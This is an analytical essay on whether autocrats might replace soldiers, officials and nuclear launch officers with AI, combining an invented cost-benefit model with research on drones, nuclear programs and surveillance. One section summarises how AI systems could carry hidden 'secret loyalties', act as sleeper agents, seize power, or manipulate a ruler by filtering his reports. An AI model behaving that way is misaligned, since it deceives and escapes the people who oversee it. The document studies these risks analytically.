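Roff considers the objection that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return. Roff agrees that this has been true so far, but points out that every system of repression so far has depended on human beings, who are corruptible and fickle. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against such systems. Roff replies only that they may or may not, depending on the type of regime, its access to money and foreign aid, and its technology.

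A reader's comment under the post describes a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots might still need many human operators, but fewer than the police they replaced. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, with digital records of everything they did, and a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. The ruler would still depend on people, but on a smaller group that is easier to supervise.

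In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height and still could not follow everyone all the time. He expects a future dictator to do the same work with cameras, phones and software. He also thinks AI could make centralized states work better by analyzing all the information that reaches the center, which Soviet officials could never do. If so, a party-based regime with a large bureaucracy has reason to adopt AI for efficiency, apart from any fear.

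Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes the argument furthest. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI that surpassed human experts, and robots that could do physical work, would remove that need. A leader could make the whole workforce loyal to himself alone, and strikes and refusals to obey would no longer constrain him. After a coup, he could also replace the allies who had helped him.

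Forethought does not expect AI to be this loyal by default, since there would be pressure to make it follow the law. But a head of state could push for loyalty instead. In one Forethought scenario, a government in a crisis hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Most autocrats would face less resistance than the head of state in that scenario.

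Neither argument compares kinds of autocracy. Roff mentions regime type only in passing, and Forethought says its account of the risk applies to any political system. Both also treat the people machines replace mainly as a burden or a danger. For a ruling party, jobs also tie people to the regime. When Roff's dictator dismisses an official to save a salary, he also removes a reason the official had to defend him.

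### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can bring these gains and losses together. Take a ruler who must decide whether to replace a particular group of people this year. The rule needs seven quantities:

- *p_h* is the chance that these people will overthrow him, or let him fall, if he keeps them.
- *p_m* is the chance that he will fall because the machines fail or someone else captures them.
- *q* is the chance that the change itself will provoke a successful coup.
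- *L* is what he loses if he is overthrown.
- *c_h* and *c_m* are the usefulness of the people and of the machines, after paying for them.
- *K* is the support he loses because he has fewer jobs and favors to hand out.

Keeping the people is worth c_h − p_h × L to him. Replacing them is worth c_m − K − (p_m + q) × L. He therefore gains by replacing them when

(p_h − p_m − q) × L > c_h − c_m + K

The left side is the reduction in the ruler's expected loss from being overthrown, and the right side is what he gives up in performance and patronage. Adding p_m to q is accurate enough when both are small.

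The numbers in the table below are invented. The worst possible loss is 100, and usefulness and patronage are measured in the same units. In every row, people do the job slightly better than machines, so c_h − c_m = 1.

| Ruler, and whom he would replace | p_h | p_m | q | L | K | Safety gained | Cost | Replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist, officers and guards | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 100 | 1 | 3.0 | 2 | Yes |
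| Party leader, officials | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | No |
| Junta, fellow officers | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 30 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | No |
| Junta, conscripts | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |

The personalist ruler replaces his officials and soldiers because he has so much to lose, even though they are less likely to betray him than the junta's officers are to betray the junta. His potential loss is 100, so the safety gained is (0.08 − 0.02 − 0.03) × 100 = 3, against a cost of 2. If his potential loss were below about 67, the gain would be smaller than the cost and he would keep them.

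The party leader gains (0.04 − 0.02 − 0.01) × 40 = 0.4 in safety. Even if the change could not provoke a coup, he would gain only 0.8, still less than the cost of 2. The gain is small because his officials pose little threat to begin with and the machines carry a risk of their own.

The junta's officers are the most dangerous group in the table, with a 0.12 chance of overthrowing the government. They are also the most able to stop their own replacement, so q is 0.08 and the safety gained is only (0.12 − 0.02 − 0.08) × 30 = 0.6. K is high, at 5, because the officer corps is the junta's base of support. Even if q were zero, the safety gained would be 3, still below K.

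Conscripts are different because they seldom start coups and have little patronage to lose. They can still bring down a junta by mutinying or refusing to fire on a crowd, and the 0.07 represents this risk. Their officers have less reason to defend them, so q is low. The junta comes out ahead by only 1.2 to 1, and that margin would vanish if q rose from 0.01 to 0.02. This could happen if officers noticed that an army with fewer soldiers needs fewer colonels. To prevent it, a junta might promise to keep the existing commands and fill them with machines instead of conscripts.

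These results depend heavily on how good the machines are. The party leader would also replace officials if the machines outperformed them by more than 0.6, while the junta would replace its officers only if the machines outperformed them by more than 3.4. As AI improves, party-based regimes may start to replace officials for much the same reason a company would, and an observer could easily mistake this for fear. The clearest evidence of fear would be a ruler choosing machines that did the job worse than the people they replaced.

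The ruler's own actions can also change the loss *L*. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. With more at stake, he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. Under the rule, a ruler who uses machines to repress his opponents may make his eventual fall more dangerous, which would give him a stronger reason to replace the next group of people.

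War can have the opposite effect. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general becomes more loyal when a serious threat is obvious to everyone. If a foreign threat lowered the personalist's p_h from 0.08 to 0.06, the safety gained would fall from 3 to 1, and he would no longer replace his officers out of fear. He might still want machines to fight the war, so an autocrat's wartime purchases are poor evidence of how he regards his own army.

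### Provoking a coup, and when to risk it

The chance that replacing people with machines provokes a coup is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, and nobody has measured it. The closest evidence is on counterbalancing, because a ruler who sets up a rival force also threatens the position of his regular army.

Kyzym found a moderate rise in counterbalancing after failed coups, and illustrated it with Sierra Leone and Turkey. This suggests that some rulers wait until the army is less likely to retaliate. Applying the result to machines assumes that officers would resent a robot guard about as much as a human one. They might resent it more, since a rival human force at least has posts for ambitious officers.

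Under the rule, a failed coup can lower q because the officers who would have resisted are in prison or under suspicion. Suppose a personalist ruler's q is normally 0.05. Replacing people with machines would then gain him 1 in safety and lose him 2, so he waits. After a failed coup, q drops to 0.02, the gain in safety rises to 4, and he goes ahead.

A failed coup can also make the remaining officers less dangerous. If the purge lowered p_h from 0.08 to 0.05 as well, the safety gained would be (0.05 − 0.02 − 0.02) × 100 = 1, the same as before the coup. So a failed coup encourages replacement only when it weakens the army's power to resist more than it reduces the danger from the people who remain. Outsiders will often find this hard to judge, but a ruler who purges an army and still distrusts it meets this condition.

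Most of the danger measured by q comes during the change, while the benefits of safer guards may last, but a one-year rule also counts q every year. For a personalist ruler with q at 0.08, that rule is enough to reject replacement. Yet each year with machines reduces his expected loss by (0.08 − 0.02) × 100 = 6 and brings a separate loss of 2, for a net gain of 4. The change itself adds an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8, once. He breaks even after two years, so he has good reason to take the risk if he expects to rule for ten, though an old or sick ruler may not.

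A ruler can also lower q by adding machines before he removes anyone. Erica De Bruin used data on state security forces in many countries and 16 case studies to show that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist them, according to Hamilton College, where she taught. A robot guard would need no such incentive, and even a small one might make plotters hesitate. K would be close to zero because everyone else would keep his job. If the ruler later stopped recruiting and let the human guard shrink through retirement, officers might never reach a point where they felt they had to act.

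### The people behind the machines

Someone has to build, repair and update the machines, and those people could become the new guardians. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat AI in public administration as delegation by a "principal" to an "agent". An agent with far more expertise than the principal is hard to monitor or overrule. Governments also depend on outside vendors, and may struggle to take the work back once they have lost their own experts. Wuttke and colleagues had democracies in mind, and their experiment tested how British citizens react to AI in government. Dependence on suppliers is at least as serious a problem for a dictator who cannot build the systems himself.

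One reply is that engineers are fewer than soldiers, have no weapons and are easier to watch. A ruler might also hire foreigners, who would have trouble governing the country themselves. But an engineer might need only to change a program to carry out a coup, while a general must win over other units or at least keep them out of the way, which gives the ruler many chances to hear of the plot.

Suppose five engineers can each alter the guard's software, and each has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one betrays him that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. In the table, the personalist stops gaining from replacement once p_m reaches 3 percent, so these five people are enough to change his decision. If every alteration required two engineers to approve it, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. This assumes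 the engineers don't conspire, and a ruler who relies on this rule has to have someone watch them.

A ruler could also buy from rival suppliers and use one system to check another. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers so that no one can use it to stage a coup. An autocrat could do the same to protect himself, as a form of counterbalancing between machines, but this would give more outsiders access to the systems that guard him.

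Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war, doubts that machines will replace people on the scale these arguments suppose. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he distinguishes substitutes, which take over a job, from complements, which become more valuable when something else becomes easier to obtain. Cars replaced horses, but they also created a need for roads, repair shops and gasoline stations. AI makes predictions easier to produce, which raises the value of data and of human judgement about how to use them. Commercial AI also depends on plentiful data and stable institutions, which war lacks. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Lindsay concludes that military AI makes people more important because it makes armed forces more complex and harder to coordinate.

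AI has become much more capable since Lindsay wrote, so fewer jobs probably still need human judgement. Lindsay's argument is also mainly about fighting other states. Guarding a building or checking officers' messages is more routine than combat, and takes place in settings the government already controls. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI more in such orderly environments, which would suit a ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion.

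The point about institutions may matter more for comparing regimes, because personalist regimes tend to have weak ones, while an established ruling party usually has personnel files, reporting routines and trained staff. If AI needs these things to work well, the ruler with the strongest motive to replace people may get the least useful machines. In the table, the personalist's advantage disappears if the gap in usefulness between people and machines grows from 1 to 2. Lindsay's argument also implies that the remaining people would matter more than before, so a ruler might fear 50 indispensable specialists more than he had feared 5,000 replaceable guards.

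### Loyalty that is only apparent

A machine that always obeys in tests may behave differently in a crisis. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. It considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest danger. A chief executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty to the next until it reached the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

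The danger exists even without a human traitor, because training may produce a system with goals that nobody intended. Such a system might cooperate until it could take power. Forethought thinks a leader could use systems like this to carry out a successful coup and later lose control to them.

A ruler cannot read his generals' minds either, but he can promote their friends, threaten their families and watch how they live. None of this works on software. Machines running the same software also lack the variety that helps protect a ruler from his human guards. If each of ten guard units independently has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot that needs six of them, the chance that at least six join is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run copies of one program with a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that turns it against the ruler, the chance is 1 in 10. Real units influence one another, so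 the true difference would be smaller, but a ruler who installs the same system everywhere still gives up much of the protection that disagreement among his guards provided.

Even if an AI system obeys reliably, the regime must decide whom it should obey. A system that obeys "the president" will also obey a man who removes the president and takes his office. A personalist ruler would therefore want the system to recognize him personally, while a party or junta would want it to recognize the office or the ruling council. A system that obeys only one man could become useless or dangerous when he dies.

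In the Spotmedia interview, Harari warns that an AI with too much power could overthrow rulers or turn them into puppets, as emperors and Soviet leaders had to fear their subordinates might. To control the United States, an AI would have to get past Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, even if it had learned to manipulate the president. In a highly centralized dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual".

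An AI system could gain power over a ruler without controlling any weapons. If one system sorted his intelligence reports, rated his officers and drafted his orders, it could lead him to dismiss anyone who distrusted it. He would still sign the orders and might feel more in control than ever.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, disputes the contrast with democracies, arguing that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and government everywhere and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as others. Neither Harari nor Veitch tests the claim, but Harari does describe a specific mechanism, which depends on how many people can contradict what the machine tells the ruler. A ruler could protect himself by consulting several systems and keeping advisers who are free to disagree with them, but those advisers would be the kind of insiders he wanted to do without. A personalist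 ruler who has already silenced such people is the easiest to deceive. With the numbers in the table, he stops gaining from replacement if this vulnerability raises his p_m by one percentage point.

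## The record in armed forces and nuclear command

Personalist rulers have pursued nuclear weapons more often than other leaders, possibly in part because scientists are less likely than soldiers to stage a coup. There is no comparable evidence that these rulers were the first to replace soldiers with machines. Armed drones are closer to what a ruler who fears a coup would want, but the main findings on who acquired them compare autocracies with democracies, not one kind of autocracy with another.

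### Who acquired armed drones

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how drones could help a ruler who distrusts his officers. To deploy a fighter squadron, the ruler has to put pilots in armed aircraft that they could turn on him. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled aircraft, loyalists could run larger units from command posts that the regime controls. The ruler might employ as many people as before, but his guards could shut down a command post more easily than stop a squadron in the air.

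Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic data on the spread of drones. They found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programs, and suggested that each had its own incentives. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were also more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would obtain the most sophisticated ones.

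*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2022) used newer data and reached a different result. It tracked which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain them, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market.

The United States observes the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement that limits exports of systems able to carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers. China does not face the same restriction. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to a summary of the research by the news site DroneXL (2020). Of the 18 countries the researchers tracked after that, 11 bought from China, including Pakistan, Egypt, Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia and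 the United Arab Emirates.

Autocrats already feared their officers before 2011, so fear alone can't explain the timing. It could still explain part of the demand, if rulers had wanted armed drones for years and nobody would sell them any. But rulers who wanted to put down a rebellion or gain prestige would also have bought drones as soon as they came on the market. Horowitz and colleagues found that status-seeking states were more likely to pursue armed drones.

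One way to separate these motives would be to compare autocracies with similar wars, budgets and access to Chinese suppliers, and see whether those with higher personalism scores bought sooner. The average scores described earlier stop at 2010, just before Chinese exports took off, so the purchases could not have influenced the scores. Even if personalist rulers did buy sooner, they might have done so because nobody could restrain them, rather than because they had a stronger motive.

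How buyers used their drones gives little support to the idea that they feared their own armies. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020) lists Turkish strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigerian strikes on Boko Haram, Iraqi strikes on the Islamic State, and Saudi and Emirati attacks in Libya and Yemen. All the targets were rebels or foreign enemies. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are also monarchies, which fall outside the comparison.

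Most of these drones needed human pilots, so buying them was at most a step toward delegation. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones in Libya had tracked and attacked retreating forces autonomously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes this as one of the first such cases. Even these drones were used against enemy troops and did not replace soldiers whom a ruler distrusted.

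### Who sought nuclear weapons

Research on nuclear weapons does separate personalist rulers from other autocrats. Many earlier studies found that regime type made little difference to which countries tried to build a bomb. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that this was because those studies had mostly compared democracies with autocracies, which grouped personaland other autocrats together even though the others had weaker motives and faced stronger constraints.

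Their data cover 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, they measured personalism with eight questions drawn from Geddes's research, much like those behind the yearly score. For later years they used an update by Joseph Wright. Stalin and Mao count as personalist on this measure, although Geddes herself classifies their regimes as party-based.

Historians disagree about when some nuclear programs began, so Way and Weeks ran their analysis on two sets of dates, one compiled by Singh and Way and the other by Jo and Gartzke.

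| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist regime-years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share for all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalists relative to others, with controls | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Program starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

The odds in the third row come from a model that leaves out countries with economies too small for a nuclear program. If another regime had a 2.1 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, a personalist regime with 4.95 times the odds would have a chance of about 9.6 percent, making it about 4.6 times as likely to do so, rather than 4.95 times.

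Way and Weeks deliberately used few control variables. Personalist rulers get into more conflicts, so controlling for conflict would remove part of the effect of personalist rule. Way and Weeks compare this to estimating the effect of education on earnings while holding occupation constant, even though education partly determines occupation. To measure the danger a country faced, they counted its neighbors, because a dictator doesn't usually determine how many there are. The result also held when they tried the conventional measures of rivalry and conflict.

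A long, unsuccessful program adds many years to the personalist total. By Singh and Way's dates, Libya pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the yearly risk of *starting* a program, with a model of the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the underlying risk at time *t*, and *x* is 1 for a personalist regime and 0 for any other. In the simplest version exp(β) was 2.49, so if another country had a 0.2 percent chance of starting a program in a given year, a personalist regime would have about a 0.5 percent chance. With only 15 or 17 starts to analyze, this result is less secure. The p-values ranged from 0.023 to 0.089 across versions, and several therefore miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

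*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), the published article, reached the same broad conclusion. It compares personalist regimes with all others, so it doesn't show how juntas differ from ruling parties. Weeks addressed that difference in an interview with *On Wisconsin*, a university alumni magazine. She said that regimes dominated by one civilian or one military man, which she calls "boss" and "strongman" regimes, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than party "machines" and juntas.

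One reason Way and Weeks give is a version of the guardianship dilemma and closely resembles the argument for replacing soldiers. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication between senior officers, which made planning and even basic training almost impossible. A nuclear program puts military power in the hands of scientists, who cannot use it against the ruler as soldiers can. On this account, the program makes the ruler safer from foreign attack without making a coup more likely.

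The statistics do not separate that reason from the others. Way and Weeks also note that personalist rulers are often narcissists who want the prestige of a bomb, that their conduct invites foreign intervention, and that nobody at home can stop them from spending the money. North Korea, for example, was reportedly spending about $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, nearly 2 percent of its estimated GDP. Any of these three factors could produce the same pattern, even if the ruler trusted his generals completely.

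The bomb deters foreign armies, but unlike a robot guard, it can't watch a barracks or arrest a colonel, so the ruler keeps his army. It may even help him keep the army's support. Way and Weeks cite Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, who argued that nuclear weapons play a key role in keeping the North Korean military behind the Kim family. If so, the program that looks most like an attempt to reduce the regime's dependence on soldiers was partly a way to keep them loyal.

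Long programs such as Libya's suggest that personalist governments may want an advanced weapon more than other governments do and still be bad at building it, for the same reasons that their armies are often ineffective. Weak institutions may delay a ruler less in acquiring drones, because he can import them, as the Chinese sales show, but he would then depend on a foreign supplier.

### Unmanned forces in Russia, China and Myanmar

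Russia, a personalist regime, has used unmanned weapons on a large scale in Ukraine and has set up a separate military branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists two of its attack drones, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet-3, as AI-enabled. Jamming is one reason to give such weapons more autonomy. A drone that depends on a radio link is useless once the enemy blocks the signal, but one that can find its own way to a target may still hit it.

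Ukraine, under an elected government, has also turned to unmanned weapons. Palladium's *War by Other Means* describes a Ukrainian operation in which robots replaced soldiers. Ukraine gave up human advantages such as tactical flexibility to ensure that it lost only robots. It was short of soldiers and fighting a country with more than three times its population. Since both sides have used unmanned weapons in the same war, Russia's use of them is weak evidence of whether Vladimir Putin trusts his officers.

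Putin's recruitment policy suggests that he was not trying to replace soldiers. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, which a ruler who mainly wanted fewer armed men would not have done. He did have reason to distrust armed men by June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary company mutinied and sent a column toward Moscow. Days later Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard, announced that his force would receive tanks and other heavy weapons, so Putin's visible response to the mutiny was to strengthen a rival force of human troops.

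China's party-based government has made the use of intelligent weapons and systems, or "intelligencisation" in UnHerd's translation, a central goal of military modernization. This goes with an older effort to collect and pool data. China displayed unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at its military parade in September 2025. The stated purpose is to fight better, and China has an obvious reason to want that because it is preparing for a possible war with the United States.

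Many autocrats rely on rival armed forces to counterbalance one another, and a footnote in Horowitz's article suggests that a single AI-run force under central control would undo this arrangement. Leninist regimes such as China tend not to set up rival forces, so Horowitz infers that they would be even more prone to use AI to centralize control.

This contradicts the ranking from the invented figures, in which the party leader had the least reason to replace anyone. Both predictions can hold if they concern different stages. A party leader may find it easier to put machines under one command because he has no rival forces to dismantle, while a personalist may gain more from removing the people. Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers suggest that there is distrust in China too, but purges are also a way to deal with distrust without machines.

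The evidence on Myanmar, where the armed forces seized power in 2021, mostly concerns imports and a shortage of troops. Russia agreed to send drones to the country in January 2021, shortly before the coup, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. The generals' opponents used cheap commercial drones heavily, notably in an October 2023 offensive that overran many army posts, so the army had a strong battlefield reason to catch up.

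In February 2024 Myanmar's junta began enforcing a conscription law, whereas the hypothetical junta in the earlier table replaced its conscripts with machines. The generals presumably knew that unwilling recruits might desert or change sides, but the machines they could get were not good enough to hold towns and roads. Doing without people would therefore have weakened the junta far more than was assumed in the table.

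| Country | Likeliest reason for unmanned weapons | Best reason to suspect distrust | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Jamming and heavy losses in Ukraine | The Wagner mutiny | Mobilization, and heavy weapons for the National Guard |
| China | Preparation for war with a strong rival | Purges of senior officers | A stated goal of fighting better |
| Myanmar | Loss of territory to rebels with drones | Unreliable conscripts | Conscription itself |

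Where a government puts its machines would be better evidence of distrust. A ruler who needs them for war sends them to the front, but one who fears his officers also has a use for them at armories, broadcasting stations and barracks near the capital. If an autonomous unit took over the defense of a palace, and the human guard then shrank while the army was still short of men elsewhere, a labor shortage or battlefield need would be a poor explanation for the change.

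### Two reasons to automate a nuclear force

A few disobedient officers in a nuclear force could block a ruler's most important order. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, argues that an authoritarian government fearing a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that only a small circle of trusted officials is involved. He gives China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples of authoritarian nuclear powers.

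Automation is attractive because it can make a launch order more likely to take effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people must cooperate and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The order takes effect with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If machines that always carry out the order replace three of the people, the probability rises to 0.95², or about 90 percent.

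But the ruler also loses protection against his own mistakes. If the order rests on a false alarm, the chance that somebody refuses falls from 23 percent to 10 percent. A ruler who removes people because they might think for themselves would also remove people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who reported a malfunction in 1983 when a warning system falsely showed an American attack.

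In a shorter version of the article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Johnson adds that a closed regime's intelligence services may distort its leaders' view of a threat. The Soviet computer program VRYAN was supposed to warn of a surprise American attack. People often fed it biased information, and the results deepened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Automation would give a frightened ruler less time to discover such an error.

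Horowitz puts more weight on the fear of losing a second-strike capability, which means having enough weapons and enough of a command system survive a nuclear attack to retaliate. Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. A government that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept an unreliable machine, because the alternative could be no retaliation at all.

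This would explain why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons and the United States has shown little. In 2018 Putin spoke of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", and the United States chose not to make its new B-21 bomber an uncrewed nuclear aircraft. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior.

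Johnson and Horowitz disagree about emphasis. Johnson also expects states with vulnerable arsenals to be more inclined to automate. Horowitz also thinks autocrats may want fewer people between themselves and the weapons, and less risk that soldiers will disobey a launch order because they secretly oppose the regime. He adds that autocrats may hesitate at first, since a ruler who wants all power for himself has reason not to give any to a machine.

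Their examples do little to settle which fear matters more. Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as vulnerable powers that might be tempted to automate, and Johnson names the same two as authoritarian powers. If North Korea automated its forces, both explanations would fit. Johnson's list also combines quite different governments. China is ruled by a party, North Korea is a family dictatorship, and Pakistan holds elections but its army has great political influence. His argument therefore doesn't predict which kind of autocracy would automate first.

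The design of an automated command system would reveal more about what a ruler fears than the decision to automate. A ruler who fears his officers wants weapons that nobody can fire without him, but those weapons could not retaliate if a foreign attack killed him. If he expects such an attack, he wants weapons that will fire even after his death, though any system that works without him might also work for people who have just removed him.

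| What to look for | Fear of his own officers | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that machines take over | Guarding weapons and carrying out the ruler's orders | Detecting an attack and passing on the order to retaliate |
| When the ruler cannot be reached | Weapons stay locked | Retaliation goes ahead |
| Timing | After a plot, mutiny or purge | After a rival gets better at destroying missiles or killing leaders |
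| When the arsenal becomes harder to destroy | Automation continues | Pressure to automate falls |

China may provide a test of the last row. It is on course to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from about 600, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. A larger arsenal should make China more confident that it could retaliate. If it nevertheless replaced the officers who handle its warheads with AI soon after a purge, that would support Johnson's explanation. If a democracy with a small, exposed arsenal automated its retaliation, that would support Horowitz's.

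When Johnson wrote, China already restrained its missile units without AI. It stored warheads apart from missiles, so a brigade that rebelled without warheads would pose no nuclear threat. There was also no evidence that China had authorized commanders to launch if its leaders died. Johnson thinks automation might appeal to China as another way to keep such strict control, but the existing safeguards also reduce the need for it. That need would grow if China kept more missiles armed and ready to fire.

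### Automation as a threat to foreigners

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons, or claim to have done so, to frighten an enemy. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer does not take that into account unless someone programs it to. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes such threats more effective.

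Researchers asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened with missiles or aircraft. Some read that humans would control the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised participants' estimates of the chance of a Russian nuclear strike by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed intervening rose from 10.9 to 20 percent.

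A later experiment presented both versions to 117 members of Parliament. The automated threat made them 9 points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates and therefore more cautious. The scenario in these experiments stated as fact that the automated system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this without showing them the software.

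Announcements of automation are poor evidence of what a ruler thinks of his officers. Schwartz and Horowitz note that governments have an incentive to bluff, since a false claim might bring the benefits of automation without the risk of an accident, and that such claims may be more credible from autocracies known to distrust their armies. A personalist ruler might therefore gain more than a junta by pretending to have replaced his launch officers while still relying on them.

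### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that puts its nuclear forces under the sole command of Kim Jong Un and gives him all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. He appoints the members of the command body that assists him. If a hostile attack endangers the command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

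The law does not mention computers or AI, and "automatically" can mean only that nobody has to make a new decision. Officers with sealed instructions could carry out the plan when they lost contact with Pyongyang, and so could a computer connected to sensors and missiles. According to most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system combined the two, using sensors and communications checks that would pass launch authority to human officers.

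Whether the plan relies on officers or a machine matters a great deal to a ruler who fears a coup. If it relies on officers, Kim has given some of them conditional authority to use nuclear weapons without him, and they might falsely claim that the condition had been met. A machine would remove that danger, but he would have to trust its sensors. Johnson's argument suggests that Kim would prefer the machine. The law does not show which he chose, so it can't be counted as a case of replacement.

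The law's wording fits a fear of losing the ability to retaliate better than a fear of insiders. It calls for a strike if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system. One would expect this from a ruler who wants foreign governments to believe that killing him would not save them, and a public law is useful for that even if no automatic system exists. The clause that reserves all decisive powers for Kim fits a fear of insiders better, but it gives authority to a person rather than a machine and leaves the soldiers who serve him in their posts.

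### What nuclear states have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have each made some public commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons, and Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz in January 2026. The American, British and French governments stated their position in a paper they submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. That year the US Defense Department also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. China's commitment dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

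Regime type could explain why a party-based government accepted a limit that Russia's personalist government has not. Russia's greater reliance on nuclear weapons would explain its silence equally well. So would a wish to keep opponents guessing, since uncertainty about automation may make a threat more effective. A comparison of one government of each kind can't separate these explanations.

The promises also don't cover everything that a ruler who fears a coup might want to automate. He could comply fully with a pledge of human control by making himself the only person who can decide on a launch, and still replace the guards at missile bases, the technicians who move warheads and the officers who relay his order.

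Outsiders also can't easily check compliance. Schwartz and Horowitz call the agreement between Washington and Beijing informal and propose a binding treaty that more nuclear powers would join and write into their domestic law. They concede that verifying it would be extremely hard, if not impossible, because no government is likely to let its enemies read the code. In a personalist regime, the domestic law would add little, since the ruler could change or ignore it.

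## The record in government offices and policing

Autocrats use AI to watch their citizens, and also to watch their own officials or take over officials' work. Only the uses aimed at officials directly address a ruler's fear that his elites will plot against him. But most of the statistical research is about citizens, and the evidence on officials comes mainly from news reports and from governments themselves.

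The two uses partly overlap. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that a dictator wants to know what both his society and his elites are doing and planning. Spyware that copies files from a dissident's phone will also copy them from a general's. Harari's comparison with the Securitate suggests that software for monitoring the public can also reduce the number of secret policemen a ruler has to trust.

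### Watching citizens

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, built an index of digital repression from experts' answers to six questions, such as how thoroughly a government monitors social media and how often it shuts down the internet. They combined it with an updated version of the regime data described earlier, for 2001 to 2017. They compared each dictatorship with itself over time so that lasting differences between countries would not distort the result. When the index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest the next year was 4 to 6 percentage points lower. The average chance was 58 percent.

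As coups have become rarer, protests have become the greater danger to dictators. Protests ended 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell from 2001 to 2017, up from 16 percent between 1946 and 2000. Coups ended only about 9 percent in the later period. A ruler who spends heavily on surveillance may therefore be more afraid of protesters than of his officers, so the spending is poor evidence that he wants to replace those officers.

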